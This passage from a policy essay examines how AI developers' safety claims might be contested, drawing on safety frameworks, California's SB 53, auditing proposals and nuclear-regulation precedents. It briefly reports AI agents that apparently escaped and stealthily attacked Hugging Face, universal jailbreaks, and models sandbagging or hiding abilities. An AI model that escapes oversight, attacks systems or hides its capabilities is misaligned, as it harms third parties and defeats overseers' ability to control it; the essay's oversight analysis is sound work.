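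The team changed the claim and also the decision, from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should invest in more controls and gather evidence for a later decision. The team also predicted that inability arguments would probably stop working for the most capable systems, citing the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face incident. This support for the earlier criticism of DeepMind is not fully independent, because two people worked on both studies.

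METR's review of Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 is evidence against the forecast. METR accepted the conclusion, which relied partly on the model being unreliable at very complex tasks, and Anthropic did not have to reduce it to a list of test results. A broad inability claim can pass a cooperative review unchanged if the model is weak enough and the reviewer has seen enough private evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) called inability the simplest and best understood argument for why a system won't do something. That may still be true, but fewer of the leading models are now weak enough for the argument to apply.

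### Safeguards

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks, so a developer that claimed nobody could get past its safeguards would probably have to withdraw that claim under either procedure. A cooperative reviewer might suggest a better claim, for example that an expert working alone needs at least seven hours to get usable answers about biological weapons.

Developers have mostly not committed to figures like that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found that none gave a measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, for its safeguards against misuse.

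Some wording in these policies already allows for occasional jailbreaks. Anthropic's standard for one level of protection was that attackers with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help. An opponent who gets one dangerous answer hasn't shown that attackers can get them consistently. Getting 50 in a row would make a much better case, but the two sides could still argue about what counts as realistic resources.

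A claim about the effort needed to defeat a system can survive if it has a date. A new attack method doesn't change the fact that a particular expert once needed more than seven hours to defeat a particular system. But customers care how long the safeguards will hold next month, and the old figure may no longer be a good guide.

However, the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed that a single attack may not refute the more important claim that the safeguards prevent serious harm.

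### Processes

A process claim usually passes a cooperative review because the developer can hand over a document that appears to prove it. If the dosing company claims that outside experts tested its system, it can produce their report. An opponent would ask for the emails too, which might reveal that the company ignored the experts' advice. Murati's testimony about OpenAI's safety board illustrates what paperwork can leave out.

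Process claims can also be tested without discovery. METR used a checklist and a follow-up question to find that Anthropic had been wrong about how it trained Claude. Other process claims concern publication, which anyone can check. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on losing control of its models. The Midas Project didn't need access to OpenAI's files to make this accusation.

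California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. Outsiders can notice a missing document, but they can't easily tell whether a company ran a test properly.

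The wording of a commitment also matters. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by briefly discussing one.

A company can also change the policy and then truthfully claim to have followed it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks. Of the important changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Where companies published an account of their revisions, they did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. OpenAI, for instance, had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version made this discretionary, and OpenAI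 did not mention the difference in its list of changes.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu used language models to check the coding, and no second person coded the material independently. Other models got similar overall results when they applied the same rules to a sample. In practice, an opponent should find the version that was in force when the company released the model.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over safety claims that Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes as deceptive. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face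 told it days later, and that it had missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

If the attorney general proves this, the claim of "constant oversight" will be very hard to defend. A promise to review the logs every week might have survived the same facts. No court has ruled on the allegations, so the case is better evidence of which claims opponents choose to attack than of what they can prove.

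### Overall risk

A reviewer assessing a claim that the risk is acceptable needs to know which harm the developer means, how likely it is and what level of risk would be too high. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. No company stated the risk it would tolerate in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but set no limit on how likely such harm could be.

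Companies also measure different things. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' policies on cyberattacks:

- **OpenAI** had a threshold based on ability, such as whether a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Google DeepMind** had one based on consequences, namely whether the model's help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale".
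- **Anthropic** had no threshold for cyberattacks in its February 2026 policy.

The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's. Each company could describe it accurately under its own policy, but a customer would struggle to compare the descriptions.

Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the average damage when one does. In a made-up example, 10,000 attempts with a 1% success rate and $1 million of damage per success would give an expected harm of $100 million a year. If a model raised the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, expected harm would rise to $180 million. The developer would then be claiming that an extra $80 million a year is acceptable, and an opponent could dispute each number separately.

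The numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set any figure for biological weapons. They had more success with AI research, where companies already define thresholds by how fast AI is improving.

The forecast for cooperative review depends heavily on whether the reviewer judges only the developer's argument, as HSE did, or also forms its own opinion of the risk, as METR did. METR might have refused Anthropic's May 2026 claim about automated research if it had applied HSE's standard.

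In court, vagueness protects the developer as long as the opponent bears the burden of proof. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere judgement that the risk is low would probably qualify, unless internal documents showed that the company believed otherwise. Opponents are more likely to attack the supporting claims about process and safeguards, as California's attorney general has done.

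### Rewriting a claim in four steps

A developer can make a broad inability claim easier to defend by removing the parts an opponent could attack. The example below is structured like the template by Goemans and colleagues, which breaks down a broad claim about cyberattacks into claims that a test can support. The test details in the last row are invented.

| Step | Claim | What an opponent would attack | What the next version drops |
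|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | Nobody has defined "unacceptable" or ruled out new kinds of attack. | New kinds of attack, and any judgement of what is acceptable |
| 1 | Even without safeguards, the model would not make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks. | One example of useful help, such as a more convincing scam email, refutes it. | Scam emails, malware, skilled attackers and most targets |
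| 2 | The model cannot give a non-expert an apprentice's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. | Nobody has tested this on real infrastructure. | Real infrastructure, and exploiting a weakness after finding it |
| 3 | The model cannot give a non-expert an apprentice's skill at a set of practice tasks in finding weaknesses. | The testers may have used poor instructions, or the model may have held back. | What better testers or later tools could achieve |
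| 4 | In tests on 2–13 March 2026, version 4.1, with a web browser and ten attempts per task, solved 31 of 80 tasks. Apprentices without AI solved 44 on average. | Only errors or omissions in the records, including those on the apprentices. | |

The final claim would probably survive a lawsuit. But suppose the head of a water company wants to know whether the model's release makes an attack on her pumps more likely. The original claim would reassure her if she could believe it. The final claim doesn't cover scam emails, skilled attackers, the pumps themselves or version 4.2.

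She could try to reason from the test result back to the original claim, but each step requires an assumption. To get from step 3 to step 2, for instance, she has to assume that the practice tasks resemble the real work. If she is 99% sure of the test result and 90% sure of each of the four assumptions, and the doubts are independent, she can be only 65% sure that the whole argument holds.

Even 90% may be too high. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, play experts and estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters in the original template was sound. For seven of them, the estimates were between 62% and 73%. One of these was that evaluators under commercial pressure would choose tasks the model does badly on. The eighth, that a scheming model would hide its abilities even after extra training, got 19%. The estimates are weak evidence, and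 more work on the safety case might remove some of the doubts, but they suggest that the hardest part is showing that the test results apply outside the test.

A developer could also weaken the original claim by stating a limit, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. For example, it could claim that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a certain amount of damage is no higher than a certain percentage. This is easier to support than a claim of no risk, and it still addresses what the water company cares about. But it would be much harder to defend in court than the test result, because the developer would need evidence about attackers as well as about its model.

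### Does contest reward lawyerly claims?

The rewriting example supports an objection to adversarial contest. A company that expects a lawsuit will publish only the last row of the table, or might say nothing, and everyone else will learn less about what it believes. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

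Some of the changes to safety frameworks look like this kind of caution. DeepMind's threshold for AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. According to Zhu, the revised version refers only to "historical rates", although DeepMind's announcement said it had sharpened its definitions. This change made the threshold vaguer rather than narrower, so the objection may understate the problem. A company that fears being proved wrong can make its claims narrower or vaguer, and vague claims are worse for the public because nobody can check them.

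However, companies were weakening their commitments before SB 53 gave them a new legal reason to. Among the eight revisions for which developers published an account, Zhu found that 78% of the important changes to existing commitments weakened them before the law took effect, and 72% did afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect, but they show no sign that the law made weakening more common. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so fear of a fine may explain little of the weakening.

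The objection is strongest when the broad claim was true and useful, and the company withdrew it only because defending it would have cost too much. Merrell Dow's experience with Bendectin shows how that can happen. The objection is much weaker when the company never had good evidence for the broad claim, because then the water company has lost only a false sense of security and can see from the narrow version which questions are still open.

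Opponents can attack the impression a company creates as well as its literal words. The FTC expected IntelliVision to support every reasonable meaning of "bias". If the developer printed its result on 80 practice tasks under the heading "Safe for critical infrastructure", a careful footnote might not be enough to defend the claim.

A developer could give customers more safety information without going back to the original claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that AI developers supply the kind of information that makers of car and railway components already provide. This would include the conditions under which the claim holds, the known ways the model fails, and test results for a specific version. The water company would then know which protections it had to supply itself.

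She would still have to design and test them, which RobotCorp's team found difficult even on paper. She may also be unable to make the developer run another test, whereas a regulator with the power to refuse approval could demand one before the model reached her.

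## Can contest be built into cooperative review?

For more than 50 years, American nuclear regulators have given people with a reason to attack safety claims a reviewer's access to private evidence. They have let outside critics cross-examine experts at hearings and have staged mock attacks on power plants. Both methods exposed weaknesses in safety claims that the regulator's staff had already accepted. But the hearings were slow, and the regulator has now agreed to let the plants run the mock attacks themselves.

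### The core cooling hearings

If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. In early 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, tested such a system on a small model with an electrically heated core. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The result weakened the case for assuming that the systems in real reactors would work, though it didn't prove that they would fail, because the model differed from real reactors.

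According to *Seventies*, an unsigned history of American reactor safety, the AEC wanted to settle the matter as quickly and quietly as possible. In June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling, which took effect immediately, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975). The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaign group, attacked the criteria, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared the group's doubts. When opponents began raising the issue in one licensing case after another, the AEC agreed to a single hearing to settle it for every plant.

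*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), the critics' own account of the hearing, lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, 18 utility companies and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups, with UCS as its technical arm. The members of the hearing board were AEC employees judging their own agency's policy. Even so, this was the first public hearing at which outsiders could investigate how the AEC had made its safety policy.

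The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half, and the transcript filled more than 22,000 pages. The AEC announced the final rule in December 1973, about two years after opening the proceeding. The changes to the interim criteria were small. For example, the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing fell from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

The hearing had larger effects outside the rule. In 1973, the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, put a new director in charge of reactor safety research and pushed for much more funding. Congress split up the AEC the following year, partly because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating the industry.

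Experiments in a larger test reactor, beginning with a nuclear test in December 1978, showed that the calculations required by the 1973 rule erred on the side of caution, but not whether the interim criteria would have been safe enough. The critics had shown the AEC that nobody had good enough evidence for the claim, roughly as HSE later did with the EPR's designers. Getting that evidence took five more years, while the plants kept running.

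### Seabrook's concrete

At the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, a chemical reaction sometimes called "concrete cancer" produces a gel that swells and cracks the concrete. The owner, NextEra, found the cracks in 2009. In 2016 it asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, to approve its method of analysing the damage.

In cooperative review, an NRC advisory committee concluded in December 2018 that NextEra's programmes gave reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC staff approved the method in March 2019 with two conditions.

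But a local group with more than 700 members, the C-10 Research and Education Foundation, had asked for a hearing in April 2017. C-10 submitted ten objections, and the NRC's independent tribunal, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, accepted five and merged them into one (NRC 2020). C-10 argued that NextEra's laboratory tests did not represent what was happening to the concrete at Seabrook, and that the company's monitoring was therefore inadequate.

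The board heard the case over four days in September 2019. C-10 had one expert witness, while NextEra and the NRC staff each had several. C-10's expert argued that the concrete might be splitting internally without cracking on the surface, where NextEra was mainly looking. NextEra replied that it had found no such splitting in about 200 cores drilled from the plant.

If NextEra had drilled in random places and examined every core properly, the rule of three would put the share of split concrete below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But NextEra had not examined every core under a microscope, which is the way to find the smallest cracks. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2020) concludes that the clean cores "fall short when compared to the potential severity" of missing a problem.

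The burden of proof helped C-10, which only had to produce enough evidence to put a point in dispute. NextEra then had to prove its side. Shin's model supports this arrangement.

The board found that NextEra had not shown the plant to be safe in this respect, but that extra conditions would solve the problem. NextEra must now examine every core under a microscope and read certain instruments every six months, instead of in 2025 and then every ten years. It must also monitor steel bars that may be overstressed, and consider more frequent checks if the concrete swells unusually fast. With these four conditions, the board ruled against C-10 and accepted a narrower version of NextEra's safety claim.

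The board refused to consider C-10's complaint that no independent scientists had reviewed NextEra's tests, because this was outside the question the board had agreed to hear. C-10 later asked the board to reconsider parts of the decision. The NRC staff supported one small request, to delete the word "significantly" from a condition, but the board denied the motion in November 2020.

The case took 40 months from petition to decision, and NucNet reported that the board had extended its deadline twice. The long case barely delayed NextEra, which could use the new method once the staff had approved it, 17 months before the board ruled. The public bore the risk, because if the monitoring had been dangerously weak, NextEra would have relied on it throughout those 17 months.

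### Mock attacks on approved plants

Before a nuclear plant can operate, the NRC has to approve its plan for defending against attackers. In 1991, the NRC also began testing the plants' defences with mock attacks. A team tries to reach the safety equipment and pretends to destroy enough of it to damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them.

*Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003), by Congress's investigative agency, GAO, examined the reports of all 80 tests up to September 2001. Plants knew their test dates up to 12 months in advance, and many used the time to train their guards or add fences and defensive positions.

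| Tests | Number | Attackers won at least once | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001, with only the planned defences | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| 1991–2001, with extra defences or training | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| 1991–2001, all | 80 | 29 | 36% |

Even the 54% may be too low. The reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 tests, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 had used more guards than the approved plan, by an average of 80%. The attackers were off-duty guards and managers who carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics, and some might have wanted the defenders to win. The NRC disagreed with many of GAO's findings and called the issues relatively minor.

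Lyman (2026), who works for UCS, gives a higher overall failure rate in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writing that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, or 47%, had failed. If GAO's count is also right, only two of the remaining 23 tests ended in failure. The plants may have improved sharply, or the two counts may define failure differently.

#### Does advance notice spoil the test?

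Some notice is unavoidable, because a plant needs one group of guards for the exercise and another in case of a real attack. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* accepts this, and reports that plants were getting about six weeks' notice by then.

The larger problem was that a plant could remove its extra defences after the test, since the NRC could hold it only to the approved plan. In November 2000, the NRC stopped letting plants add guards or barriers for the tests. The Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear facilities, gives them up to a year's notice of an exercise, but any defences that a facility adds for it become part of its permanent plan. An AI developer that strengthens its filters before a red team arrives could face the same rule.

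Plants now do much better. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* classes 30 of the 33 exercises in 2025 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. The 33 include exercises at one fuel facility. Since 2018, no more than two exercises a year have been ineffective, and the NRC rated all of those failures as having very low security significance. But NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the exercises still revealed weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in the plants' written plans.

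#### Who should run the attack?

The industry has objected to these tests for decades. According to Lyman, the NRC cancelled them in 1998 and restored them only after staff leaked their concerns to the press. The NRC was about to let plants test themselves when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made that politically difficult. In 2005, Congress required the NRC to run the tests every three years.

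In April 2026, the commissioners moved back towards self-testing. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) gives plants a larger role in designing the scenarios, and after the current three-year cycle the NRC will observe exercises that the plants conduct. It will also stop labelling exercises as effective or ineffective.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that the scenarios would be more realistic because plant operators know their buildings best, and that both sides would concentrate on learning if there were no winner or loser. The changes also save time. NRC staff had proposed cutting annual inspection hours from 287 to between 149 and 170. Lyman replies that operators could tilt the exercises in their own favour, and questions whether the 2005 law allows the change.

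Groom may be right that plants would learn more from an exercise they don't fear failing. But outsiders would learn less, because a good result would no longer mean that a plant had withstood an attack designed by someone else. Industry bodies already manage the teams that play the attackers, although the NRC supervises them. An AI developer that helps choose its red team's methods creates the same problem.

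### Other ways to add an opponent

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" in 1967 to settle scientific disputes that affect public policy. An advocate for each side would list factual claims, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. Scientists from neighbouring fields would hear cross-examination on the disputed claims and publish their conclusions, leaving the policy decision to elected politicians. A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment in 1976, but the federal government never set up a permanent science court.

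Separating the facts from the decision is difficult. At Seabrook, NextEra's count of clean cores was much less contentious than whether the count was good enough, given what might happen if it was misleading. A science court could probably settle whether an AI system solved 31 of 80 practice tasks, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Kantrowitz's list of agreed facts would still be useful in an AI review, because it would stop both sides from arguing about things they don't dispute.

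Some courts have experts testify together, a method developed largely in Australia and nicknamed "hot-tubbing". The experts meet beforehand and write down where they agree, where they disagree and why. In court, the judge leads a discussion in which they can question each other. English civil courts have had formal rules for this since 2013.

A direct conversation like this might have shown Barr and NHTSA within minutes that they were assuming different throttle positions. Joint testimony is also much cheaper than a neutral panel like the one Judge Pointer appointed in the breast implant litigation. But a confident speaker can dominate the discussion, and experts who share a mistaken assumption won't challenge each other on it.

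Opponents also need money. California's utilities regulator makes utility companies pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to its decisions, and the companies recover the money from customers. C-10 could probably have qualified under such a rule, since it won four conditions even though it lost the case. But Congress has long barred the NRC from paying groups like C-10.

Paying only for useful contributions discourages frivolous objections, but the group must cover its own costs first and may never recover them. If it has a 40% chance of qualifying, it must receive 2.5 times its costs when it succeeds to break even on average. A rule that repays only the costs therefore works best for groups with savings or another reason to take part. The rule also encourages them to raise the objections that the regulator is most likely to accept.

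The cheapest option may be for the reviewer to set up a second team to write a counter-case, as Barrett and colleagues suggest with their outside challengers. This team would have the same access as the first but get credit only for valid defeaters. Suppose the first team has a 60% chance of finding a serious fault. A second team that is equally good and fully independent would raise the chance to 84%. If shared assumptions mean the second team finds only 30% of the faults the first missed, the chance rises to 72%. The second team should therefore include people with different training, and their careers shouldn't depend on the developer or the first team.

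### Three proposals for AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers, using private evidence. An audit would cover the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is about as rigorous as the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems.
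- Level 2 involves more private information and less reliance on the company's own statements. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. For especially sensitive material, a few auditors might read it on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them. Each finding would come with conditions and expire when those conditions no longer held. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

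This is stricter than the review most AI developers now accept, but it is still cooperative because nobody in the process gains from defeating the claim. Brundage and colleagues do want rules to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors, and a body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

#### Should insurers replace auditors?

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer selects and pays them. Several proposed laws would create this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which approval from such an organisation would help a company in court.

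The article proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that believes a false safety claim may have to pay for the resulting harm so, like an opponent, it has a financial reason to look for faults. But it can ask for private evidence before it agrees to cover the developer.

Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance per year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year, so it has no financial reason to demand precautions that cost more than that, even though the total expected harm is $1 billion a year. Some insurers have also sought to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. Even a careful insurer might keep its findings private, so the public would know only that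 the developer is insured.

#### Is there enough to verify?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the debate about auditing skips a step, because AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

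She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety work, which they rarely share privately. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. The forum post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly favours risk reports, which compile the evidence and discuss the biggest problems, over safety cases, in which a company argues that it is safe.

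Brundage and colleagues disagree that publication is mostly sufficient, because some important details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. The disagreement arises partly because the two sides have different claims in mind. An auditor with access to the records can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised. For an overall risk judgement, there may be little to audit until somebody has gathered better evidence, and early approval could mislead people.

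Publishing the evidence would also let opponents examine it without anyone having to appoint them. C-10's expert could attack NextEra's tests because he could study them. But a hostile expert still has to study the published data before anyone can say it has survived a contest.

### Would it work for AI?

Secrecy is the most common objection, and the Seabrook hearing partly answers it. The hearing used NextEra's confidential technical information, C-10's expert submitted both public and non-public testimony, and the board published a redacted decision. An AI regulator could give an opposing expert the same access as its own staff, under the same penalties for leaks. Under that arrangement, a second expert would have read the redacted evidence in METR's November study of Anthropic. Details that could help someone build a weapon are harder to share, and a regulator might have to restrict them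 to people with security clearance.

Cotra accepts that some redactions are inevitable. When she and her colleagues at METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, they published a description of their methods but not their code or prompts. An opponent could criticise their reasoning but couldn't easily rerun the analysis.

Speed is a harder problem. The Seabrook board took six months just to decide which objections to hear, and a developer might replace its model in that time. One solution is to hold the contest after release, as at Seabrook, but that is dangerous if the harm could be sudden or the model is open-weight. Another is to contest a method that applies to many models, as the core cooling hearings did for reactors. Experts could spend a year arguing about how to detect sandbagging, and reviewers could then apply the result to each new model in days. For individual models, a short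 attack with a fixed deadline is more practical. The NRC's inspectors spend only two weeks at a plant for each round of mock attacks.

Independent experts are scarce too, and Brundage and colleagues list the supply of auditors among their most urgent problems. If a regulator has ten qualified people and assigns five to attack the claim, only five are left to review it. Strict rules against moving between jobs at auditors and developers would make auditors more independent but shrink the pool further. The regulator could reserve its opposing team for claims where a mistake could cause serious harm. Seabrook suggests that a single well-prepared expert can make a difference if the developer bears the burden of proof.

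Finally, developers may publish less if publication invites attack. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worried about this. The core cooling hearings would not reassure a cautious company, because they produced hostile headlines and damaged the AEC's credibility while the rule changed only slightly. A law could require all developers to publish a minimum amount of evidence, so that the most open company isn't the only one under attack. A reviewer with the power to refuse a claim could also treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse it.
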